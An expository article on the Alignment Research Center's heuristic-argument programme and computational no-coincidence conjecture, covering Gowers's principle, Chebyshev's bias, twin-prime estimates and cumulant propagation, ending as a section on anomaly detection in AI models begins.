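# Heuristic arguments and the computational no-coincidence conjecture

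## Surprising facts about computations and what counts as a reason for them

A heuristic argument supports a conclusion without proving it, and can be overturned by further argument. Mathematicians use such arguments to judge which unproved statements are likely to be true. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a formal statement about when such arguments must exist. It is roughly that whenever a computation has a property far too unlikely to be an accident, its structure contains a short, checkable explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, proposed the conjecture as part of its work on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests. ARC hopes to use the internal structure of neural networks to explain formally what they do, and so predict their behaviour better than random testing can.

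A bank might train a neural network to spot fraudulent transfers. The network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. An automatic process adjusts its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The bank's engineers might then test the network on a million new transfers and find that it gets every one right. They can inspect all the weights and replay any calculation step by step, but they cannot tell from the weights why the answers are right or whether they will continue to be.

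The million tests do support a statistical estimate. If the network errs on a fraction $p$ of transfers, the chance of seeing no error in $N$ independent tests is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds $3/N$. So the engineers can be fairly confident that the error rate is under three in a million. A bank with a billion transfers a year could still see 3,000 errors. For more common events, an estimate of a proportion $p$ from $N$ samples is typically off by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. These estimates hold only while new transfers resemble the tested ones, and a fraudster who studies the network will try to create transfers that differ from them.

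*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats the low loss of a trained model such as GPT-4 as a surprising mathematical fact. The model's loss, or average error on the training examples, is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC believes that some structure in the trained network explains the difference, even if no human could understand the explanation. It bases this on a more general belief about mathematics.

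### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) worked through several cases. The simplest concerns whether π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits: each single digit a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians firmly believe that it is, but when Gowers wrote, nobody could even rule out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on.

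Gowers gives a two-step argument for believing that π is normal. First, if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Second, nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows clearly within the first million digits, but people had computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. The first step is an instance of what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that there is a reason whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics".

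The principle shifts the question from whether a statement is true to whether a certain kind of reason exists. This helps with an old puzzle about what "probably true" can mean for a statement that is already either true or false. Gowers interprets calling π "almost certainly normal" as judging that the kind of reason needed to make it non-normal is very rare.

The word "outrageous" matters because a coincidence needs a reason only when it is too unlikely to be explained by the number of places one could have looked. To illustrate a different point, Gowers took five digits from the middle of $2^{1200}$, added them to a million and got 1,006,441. This number is prime, though only about 7% of numbers in that range are. That doesn't need a reason. About a thousand statements can be specified with ten bits, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten of them will be true by luck.

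Gowers bases the principle on mathematical experience and has no proof of it. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes the idea that every coincidence must have a reason as an unproved and unprovable belief that most of his colleagues take for granted. The informal claim is hard to test, because anyone who meets an unexplained coincidence can say that the reason has not been found yet. ARC looked for a formal version partly because it wanted to argue about something more definite.

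### Proof, induction and heuristic reasons

Someone might believe a mathematical statement on at least three grounds. A proof derives the statement from axioms by steps that a reader or a machine can check, and it rules out exceptions. Induction extends a pattern from examined cases to the rest, as the bank does when it trusts its million tests. A heuristic reason identifies something in how the objects are built that would make the statement true, or would make its failure an unlikely coincidence, but it leaves gaps that a proof would have to fill.

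Induction and the no-coincidence principle are easy to confuse because both start from a striking pattern. ARC uses the hypothetical case of π with 3s making up 11% of the digits instead of 10%. Suppose the excess appeared in the first million digits. For random digits, the typical error in that share is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/10^6}$, or 0.03 percentage points, so an excess of a full point would be 33 times the typical error and have a probability below $10^{-234}$. Someone reasoning by induction would expect about 11% of the next million digits to be 3s, whereas someone applying Gowers's no-coincidence principle would conclude only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits.

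The two can therefore fail separately. If the excess went on for ever and no reason for it existed, induction would have succeeded and the principle would be false. The opposite case has a real example, which Gowers discusses:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is not an integer, but its first twelve decimal places are all 9s, so anyone who had computed only those might well have inferred that it was. Advanced number theory gives a series for this number that begins $640320^3 + 744$, and all the remaining terms are tiny, which explains both why the 9s appear and where they stop.

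This is the more worrying case for the bank. Perhaps every fraud in its data came from an account less than a month old, and the network has learned to check little besides the account's age. That would fully explain the million correct answers, but we would also expect the network to fail as soon as someone commits fraud from an older account. More tests on the same kind of data would not reveal the problem, but an explanation of the network's success might.

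Heuristic arguments can also support statements that may have no proof. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave an example on the website Edge: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, and at most two of the $9 \times 10^{d-1}$ numbers with $d$ digits are powers of five. So the chance of a hit falls about tenfold with each extra digit, and once the small cases have been checked, the remaining chances add up to almost nothing. Dyson thought the statement was true but unprovable, because he believed digits this random have no pattern that a proof could use. His argument would fail if someone found a hidden relation between the two sets of digits. Heuristic arguments are typically open to being overturned by new information in this way.

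### Chebyshev's bias, a reason that came before the proof

ARC's example of an outrageous coincidence that turned out to be true comes from the primes. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run each kind makes up half of the total. In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev remarked in a letter that primes with remainder 3 seemed to be more common. *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis* (Alamadhi, Planat and Solé, 2011) gives 26,861 as the first point, counting upwards, at which primes with remainder 1 outnumber those with remainder 3.

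*The centre of mass of the primes and a reflection of Chebyshev's bias* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026), which studies a related bias, notes that the heuristic reason is the squares of primes. The count expected to split evenly between remainders 1 and 3 on division by 4 includes powers of primes as well as primes, with each square $p^2$ counting as half a prime. But the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, because $(2k+1)^2 = 4k(k+1)+1$. The squares therefore add only to the count for remainder 1, so fewer primes should leave that remainder to keep the two counts about equal. There are about $2\sqrt{x}/\log x$ primes up to $\sqrt{x}$, so the expected shortfall is half of that, $\sqrt{x}/\log x$. At a million this is about 72, among some 78,500 primes.

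Turning this into a proof requires controlling everything else that affects the score. The other contributions come from the zeros of a Dirichlet L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function that separates primes by remainder. Each zero adds a wave to the difference between the two counts. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, so every wave has the same order of size as the bias. A zero with a larger real part would add a wave that eventually becomes much larger than the bias. A second assumption, the linear independence hypothesis, is that no whole-number relation links the heights of the zeros. Under this assumption, the waves behave like independent random variables.

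Under both assumptions, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed in 1994 that the 3s lead 99.59% of the time. This figure is a logarithmic density, in which the stretch from one million to ten million counts as much as the stretch from ten million to a hundred million. Jerzy Kaczorowski proved under GRH that the ordinary percentage has no limit. His result refuted a conjecture by Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán that the 3s lead 100% of the time in the ordinary sense. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts the conjecture.

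ARC could therefore write in 2025 that the bias had a heuristic explanation but a proof only under strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Part of that condition has since been proved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, the case that matters here, among the five main theorems, and independent checkers accepted the full proof.

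As a result, several forms of the bias are now theorems. Chebyshev conjectured that the sum of $(-1)^{(p-1)/2}e^{-xp}$ over the odd primes tends to minus infinity as $x$ shrinks to zero. The 3s carry the minus sign, so this means their lead grows without limit. Platt and Trudgian (2018) explain in *Fujii's development on Chebyshev's conjecture* that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, and separately Edmund Landau, had shown this conjecture to be equivalent to GRH for the L-function in question. In *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, Hayani (2025) used GRH alone to show that if each prime counts for $1/\sqrt{p}$, the 3s lead for 100% of values of $x$ in the ordinary sense. Kaczorowski's result no longer depends on an assumption either.

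The 99.59% figure still depends on the linear independence hypothesis, which does not follow from GRH. Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi assumed both hypotheses when stating their own densities in November 2026. So mathematicians understand the best-known form of the bias but have not fully proved it.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof but does not yet have a readable explanation. In 2023, Gowers had put the probability that it was true at 90% or better, on heuristic grounds. The proof runs to 17 million lines. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up on it as slop after it passed 250,000 pages. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certify the result and look forward to work that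 will explain its ideas. ARC would accept a reason that only a machine can follow, and it does not require a proof. It wants something closer to the argument from squares, written out so that a computer can check it.

### Circuits, certificates and the cost of checking

A formal version of the principle needs a standard way to represent computations, and ARC uses circuits. A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits and passes them through gates, each of which performs a simple operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The size of the circuit is the number of gates. A neural network with fixed weights and finite-precision numbers is equivalent to a very large Boolean circuit.

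An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. In a reversible circuit, every gate maps inputs to outputs one to one, so one can run the whole computation backwards. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits and flips the third when the first two are both 1. It swaps 110 with 111 and leaves the other six strings unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original input. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ one-to-one gates on three bits. A circuit built from them permutes the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits.

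A circuit with 100 input bits has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, too many to try one by one. Computer scientists therefore distinguish methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of the input size (polynomial time) from those whose running time grows exponentially. Polynomial-time methods count as fast. Long multiplication is one example, since it takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers. Trying all $2^n$ inputs to a circuit with $n$ input bits takes exponential time.

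Some questions are hard to answer but have answers that are easy to check. For example, finding an input on which a circuit outputs 1 may take impractically long, but a single run of the circuit confirms that the input works. The input is a certificate, and the fast procedure that reads the question and the certificate and then accepts or rejects is a verifier. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have polynomial-length certificates that a polynomial-time verifier can check. Alpöge's proof shows how much harder finding can be than checking. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but one of the programs that Sutherland ran checked the proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

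The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. One example is whether a given circuit outputs 1 on every input. A single input on which it doesn't output 1 proves that the answer is no, but there is no obvious certificate for a "yes" answer. A few problems have certificates for both answers. For example, to prove that a number has a factor below $k$, one can give the factor, and to prove that it has none, one can give the complete list of its prime factors, all at least $k$. If every coNP question also had short certificates for "yes" answers, NP and coNP would be the same class. Gowers calls this an extraordinary consequence, and few complexity theorists expect it.

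The claim that a bank's network never approves a transfer to a blocked account covers every possible input. A single counterexample would refute it, but random tests may never find one, and if NP and coNP differ, some true claims of this kind about circuits have no short proof. ARC's conjecture requires less than a proof. It says there is a verifier that accepts some short hint for every reversible circuit with a certain very surprising property, but rejects every hint for all but a small fraction of random circuits.

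## 2022: Estimating by assuming independence until shown otherwise

ARC's first attempt was broader than its later work on reversible circuits. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, all then at ARC, asked whether a computer program could weigh heuristic arguments about any precisely defined quantity, much as a proof checker verifies proofs. They did not find such a program, but they listed the properties it should have, described the best candidate they could build, and explained why they thought it inadequate.

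They start from a rule for guessing the average of a product. Write $E[X]$ for the average value of $X$. For any two quantities,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, measures how far $X$ and $Y$ tend to rise and fall together. The two separate averages are often easy to work out, while the covariance is hard. The presumption of independence is to take the covariance to be zero until someone points out a reason why it isn't. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Zero is the natural guess because someone who knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related has no more reason to expect a positive covariance than a negative one.

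The mathematician Terence Tao had stated nearly the same rule in a 2012 blog post, and the ARC researchers credit him. They added the problem of turning the rule into a general formal system.

### Counting twin primes

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to know how many pairs there are below one million without listing them. By the prime number theorem, about one in every $\ln t$ numbers near $t$ is prime, which near a million is about one in 14. If the primality of $t$ told us nothing about the primality of $t+2$, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln t)^2$. Adding this up over all numbers below a million gives

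$$\int_2^{10^6} \frac{dt}{(\ln t)^2} \approx 6{,}247.$$

The simpler formula $N/(\ln N)^2$ gives only 5,239, because it uses the density of primes near $N$ for the whole range, and primes are more common among smaller numbers.

But $t$ and $t+2$ are not independent, because if one is odd, so is the other. Both are odd half the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter, so we should double the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Neither number is a multiple of 3 exactly when $t$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which happens a third of the time. Independence would give $\frac23 \times \frac23 = \frac49$, so we should multiply by $\frac34$. The same reasoning gives a factor of $(1-2/p)/(1-1/p)^2$ for every odd prime $p$.

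| Divisibility taken into account | New factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| By 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | 1.3203 in total | 8,248 |

The last row is the estimate that Hardy and Littlewood conjectured in 1923. *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) presents statistics that support their formula for numbers as large as $10^{600}$. The true count below one million is 8,169, according to *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), so the corrected estimate of 8,248 is about 1% too high. If twin primes were scattered at random with the same density, their number would typically differ from the expected value by about $\sqrt{8248}$, or 91, so an error of 79 is roughly what we would expect from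 chance alone.

The estimate in the second row of the table is further from the truth than the one in the first. Accounting only for the fact that $t$ and $t+2$ are both odd or both even increases the error from 1,922 pairs to 4,325, though the argument is valid. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, so they don't require every new argument to improve it.

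They also distinguish two ways a heuristic estimate can fail. One is luck, as with the 79 pairs. The other is an overlooked relation that the probabilities don't account for. For example, for pairs of primes that differ by 1, the same default predicts 6,247 below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Even a probability of 1 from a heuristic argument can therefore be revised.

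Fermat's last theorem, that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is above 2, provides examples of both small and large revisions. For $n=4$, Christiano and colleagues treat "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent and get a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so only cases without a common factor should count, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two further details about how fourth powers are spread out raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. These revisions barely change the conclusion. For $n=3$, however, assuming independence leads to an estimate of infinitely many solutions. This assumption fails because a formula turns any solution into a much larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to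 come from a smaller one in this way. Since no small ones exist, the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression for a number and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns an estimate of that number. By contrast, a proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and may report that the statement is still undecided rather than proved or disproved. ARC later adopted the notation $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of $X$ given the arguments in the set $\Pi$. To get the probability of a statement, let $X$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

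The estimator has to run quickly, and someone else has to supply its arguments, just as someone has to supply the proof to a proof checker. It takes a set of arguments as input because a single heuristic argument is never conclusive. If Alice finds a reason to think a statement is true and Bob finds a reason to think it is false, the estimator should combine the two.

Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

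- The estimate of a written-out constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up. For any constants $a$ and $b$, the estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times that of $Y$.
- Proofs count as arguments. Anyone with a proof that $X \ge 0$ can turn it into a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above zero, whatever other arguments $\Pi$ contains.
- An argument that is irrelevant to $X$ leaves the estimate of $X$ unchanged.
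- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If $\Pi$ contains no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\mathbb{G}(XY \mid \Pi) = \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi)\,\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The other conditions are exact, and together they imply that if someone proves $X = Y$, the estimates of $X$ and $Y$ must also be equal. The proof shows that $X-Y$ and $Y-X$ are both at least zero, so the estimates of both differences must be at least zero. Since estimates are additive, this is only possible if the estimates of $X$ and $Y$ are equal.

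A simple estimator can easily break these rules. Its arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the best bounds so far. If $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them, then the estimator only has the bounds 0 and 1 for each of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. It therefore estimates each product as $\frac12$, and the four estimates add up to 2. But the products provably add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of $\frac14$ for each product, and these estimates add up to 1.

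In 2022 the ARC researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also thought that having all six might not be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

### Means, covariances and cumulants

To make the problem more manageable, they proposed estimating the probability that a Boolean circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. The simplest method applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input bit is 1 with probability $\frac12$, the probability that an AND gate outputs 1 is estimated as the product of the probabilities for its two inputs, and the other gates have similar rules.

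Assuming independence can give estimates that sampling cannot in practice. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If all its intermediate bits behave independently, a random input gives an output of all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$, and there is a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input does so. Distinguishing a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ by sampling would take about $2^{256}$ samples.

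The method goes wrong when two gates share an input. Take three random bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, compares $a$ with $c$ and sends the result to two AND gates. The second input is "$a$ or $b$" for one AND gate and "$b$ or $c$" for the other. A final XOR gate compares the outputs of the two AND gates. The method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability $\frac12 \times \frac34 = \frac38$, which happens to be right. If the two AND gates were independent, they would differ with probability $2 \times \frac38 \times \frac58 = \frac{30}{64}$, or 47%. They actually differ for only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001, or 25% of the time. Christiano and colleagues obtain the same figures for their own small circuit. Both AND gates output 1 a quarter of the time, rather than the $\frac{9}{64}$ predicted by independence, and accounting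 for this correlation would correct the final estimate.

A better method therefore has to track relations between gates. The paper develops one for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply ordinary numbers. The inputs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation applies the same gate-by-gate method to these circuits. It computes the mean of a sum as the sum of the means, and estimates the mean of a product as the product of the means. For the circuit $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because $z_2$ appears in both factors and the mean of $z_2^2$ is 1.

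Covariance propagation also carries an estimate $\sigma_{ij}$ of the covariance between each pair of gates. When a gate $k$ multiplies gates $i$ and $j$, with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, the rules are

$$\mu_k = \mu_i\mu_j + \sigma_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_{k\ell} = \mu_j\,\sigma_{i\ell} + \mu_i\,\sigma_{j\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is any other earlier gate. In the example, the two factors have covariance 1, so the estimate becomes $0 \times 1 + 1 = 1$, as it should be. The rule for means is exact if its ingredients are. The rule for covariances ignores any three-way relation between $i$, $j$ and $\ell$, which is correct when the three jointly follow a bell curve but not in general.

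Covariance propagation ignores higher-order correlations, which makes its estimate wrong for a circuit that computes $z^6$ from a standard normal input $z$. Let the first gate compute $w = z^2$, the next $w^2$, and the last $w^2 \times w$. Covariance propagation correctly gives $w$ a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. It then gives $w^2$ a mean of $1 + 2 = 3$ and a covariance with $w$ of $2 + 2 = 4$. Its estimate for the last gate is therefore $3 \times 1 + 4 = 7$, whereas the true mean of $z^6$ is 15.

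The missing 8 is the third cumulant of $w$. Cumulants generalize means and covariances to larger groups of variables. The cumulant of one variable is its mean and that of two variables is their covariance. For three, it is whatever remains of the average product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] - E[X]E[Y]E[Z] - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)E[Z] - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)E[Y] - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)E[X].$$

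Cumulant propagation tracks some cumulants through the circuit and sets the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence. It assumes by default that a group of variables has no joint relation beyond those already noticed among its smaller subgroups.

| Method | Estimate for $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$ | Estimate for $z^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance propagation | 1 | 7 |
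| Cumulant propagation, tracking the cumulants that matter | 1 | 15 |
| True mean | 1 | 15 |

A heuristic argument is now a list of the cumulants worth tracking. A circuit with $n$ gates has about $n^2$ pairs of gates and $n^3$ triples, and if the important relations involve very large groups, tracking every group up to that size would take exponential time. A short list that contains the important cumulants can keep the calculation fast, though finding that list may be hard. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) still left open whether estimators of this general kind can match random sampling on very deep neural networks with random weights.

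### Squares with negative averages

Cumulant propagation has all the properties on the list except respect for proofs. It can estimate that the average of a square is negative. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.9, as is that of $Y$ with $Z$, and nobody has calculated the covariance of $X$ with $Z$. Expanding the square gives

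$$E[(X-2Y+Z)^2] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = -1.2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

Setting the unknown covariance to zero makes the average $-1.2$, which is impossible. Zero is a poor guess here because $X$ and $Z$ both follow $Y$ closely and so must be related to each other. Assuming as little as possible beyond the known covariances gives a more sensible guess of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which makes the average $0.42$.

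The problem with covariances can be fixed, but the fix makes the calculation slower. For higher cumulants, the researchers knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. In some cases, a best "assume as little as possible" distribution doesn't even exist. The same problem arises with Boolean circuits, where the method can return probabilities below 0 or above 1.

One could replace every negative estimate of a square with zero. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" rejects this partly because the estimate of a sum would no longer always equal the sum of the estimates, and partly because it wastes information. An example is the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. An $n \times n$ matrix has $n!$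 of them, so a heuristic argument might include only a few of the larger ones. For an important class of matrices, the full sum is provably never negative, but the sum of the calculated products can be. Estimating the permanent as zero would then amount to claiming that the remaining products exactly cancel the calculated ones. A reasonable estimator should do better than that, but in 2022 nobody knew how to do so in polynomial time.

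### Valid, spurious and cherry-picked arguments

The main open problem in the paper is to find an estimator that accepts intuitively valid heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Nobody has a definition of a spurious argument, so Christiano and colleagues approach it through cases where the right estimate seems secure. Let $\mu$ be the Hardy–Littlewood estimate for the number of twin primes below some large number. A further argument that changed it substantially would be a sensation in number theory, so any argument that moves the estimator far from $\mu$ is probably a bad one. They therefore ask for a formal version $\pi$ of the original argument such that

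$$\mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi) \approx \mu \quad \text{for every set } \Pi \text{ that contains } \pi,$$

even if an adversary chose the rest of $\Pi$. An estimator could pass any fixed list of such tests by storing the answers, so the researchers planned to keep a private set of test cases.

It is easy to write down rules that fail. Harald Cramér's model treats the primes as a random set that contains each number $t$ with probability $1/\ln t$. To allow for corrections such as the factor of 1.32, one might let people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. This rule fails because one can reach any conclusion by choosing the property carefully.

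Cherry-picking is a different problem, because every argument involved is correct. For example, a sum might have a hundred terms, fifty equal to $+1$ and fifty to $-1$, where the only way to learn a term's sign is to compute it. The default estimate is 0, which is correct. Someone who presents calculations of only the fifty positive terms will move the estimate to 50, because the estimator receives the arguments but no information about how they were selected.

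The estimate can go wrong even when someone argues the other side. Suppose a third of the terms of a sum are 2 and the rest are $-1$, so they average zero. The advocate of a large total can reveal a 2 at each turn, while the opponent can only reveal a $-1$, so the estimate rises every round. For one infinite sum of this kind with gradually shrinking terms, the researchers show that the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite. Such failures can also happen when upper and lower bounds on the answer have been proven.

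In 2022 they thought the problem was confined to badly behaved quantities like these. They wrote that if it also affected ordinary quantities, it would put the whole project in doubt.

### The 2024 attempt to make errors unpredictable

Two years later, ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected for them.

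Their running example is the sum $Y$ of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information, each digit averages 4.5 and the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, which is exact. Now suppose the estimator has seen only the first proof, and we ask it to estimate what its own estimate will be after the second. The answer should be 90.5, its current estimate. In general, if $\Pi'$ is a part of $\Pi$, then

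$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

This property, called iterated estimation, is modeled on a standard law of probability theory. A second property, error orthogonality, requires that the error in one estimate have an estimated correlation of zero with the estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments or a subset of them. If the estimated correlation were not zero, one could improve the first estimate by adding a suitable multiple of the second.

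A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own output and handling them as a special case, without being any better at estimating. Both properties also concern how the estimator estimates its own output, so they give little guidance on how it should answer simple questions.

So the researchers tried a version that refers to actual errors. It fixes a probability distribution over expressions and requires (true value − estimate) × $X$ to average zero, where $X$ is some easily computed predictor. For example, if the expressions have the form $2c_1 + 3c_2$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ independent and standard normal, an estimator that returns $3c_2$ has error $2c_1$. This error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimator meets the requirement when $X$ is a constant or the estimate itself, but not when $X$ is $c_1$, which predicts the error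 exactly.

Two case studies went badly. The first tried to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables. Finding a linear estimator that is accurate with respect to even a small, simple set of predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. The second tried to estimate the permanent of a matrix. Ordinary linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returns a negative value for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural formula avoids that mistake but is not accurate. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and asked whether some other formal version of the principle would work. Their paper gave ARC a plausible new test for estimators but did not produce an estimator.

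### Estimates and reasons

Random sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, but like the bank's million tests, it reveals nothing about why a circuit behaves as it does, which is what ARC wanted to know. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguished deductive estimators, which work forwards from a circuit's structure, from inductive ones, which use some of its outputs to predict the rest. Suppose a sum has $2^{256}$ terms, and a thousand of them, chosen at random, all equal 7. An inductive estimator would put the total at about $7 \times 2^{256}$, while a deductive one would correct its estimate only for those thousand terms. The researchers could not define this difference formally. Forbidding randomness does not capture it, because a fixed list of haphazard-looking inputs works as well as a random sample and explains just as little.

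The distinction between inductive and deductive estimators matters for Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which they restated in terms of estimators. They called an estimator sound if, whatever arguments drive its probability for a true statement towards zero, some further argument brings that probability back up. An inductive estimator does this almost automatically, by becoming more confident as confirmed cases accumulate. If a deductive estimator were sound, every true general statement would have a reason for being true. They doubted that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound.

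Their evidence was informal. They took a random sample of the 105 pages that Wikipedia listed as unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

For circuits, soundness requires a limit on the length of explanations. Trying all $2^n$ inputs proves any true statement about a circuit with $n$ input bits, but it explains nothing, because the success of all $2^n$ checks is as surprising as the original fact. A good explanation must remove more surprise than it introduces, so it must be short.

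One might still object that the programme treats proof and statistics as parts of one theory when they are merely used side by side. A quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so assuming independence gives an estimate that $\frac{1}{24}$ are both. The true share is $\frac{1}{12}$, because both kinds are even, and the two conditions are independent among even numbers. Arithmetic proves that correction, and treating whatever is left over as random is ordinary statistics. On this view, the twin prime estimate shows only that simple statistical models often work well in number theory, and it is not evidence of a deeper theory that has proof and statistics as special cases.

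Christiano and colleagues had answered part of this in 2022. They wanted general rules from which random models like Cramér's would follow. Each of these models covers a narrow range of questions, and mathematicians decide informally when to trust it.

The no-coincidence principle gives a stronger answer. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits and 5 output bits never outputs 00000. A random function would have this property with probability $(31/32)^{2^{20}}$, or about $10^{-14{,}458}$, so we would expect a reason. Now suppose someone proves, by tracing the wires, that the last output bit depends on only three of the inputs. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a random function of them is always 1 with probability $\frac{1}{256}$, and if the last bit is always 1, the output is never 00000. The proof about the wires does not establish the property, but combining it with the statistical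 estimate raises the property's estimated probability to about $\frac{1}{256}$, which makes it only a mild coincidence. If surprising behaviour in circuits generally has reasons, many of those reasons will probably combine proof and statistics in this way, and a theory of them would need to include both.

That is a good case for studying the two together, but it assumes that the reasons exist and are short enough to use. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide which parts of a circuit to treat as random, and a formal estimator was meant to replace that judgement with a rule.

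## 2022 to 2024: Using explanations to flag unusual behaviour and rare failures in models

ARC wanted to use heuristic explanations for two practical tasks. The first, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, is to notice when a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. The second, low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model will do something so rare that no feasible number of tests would show it.

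### The diamond in the vault

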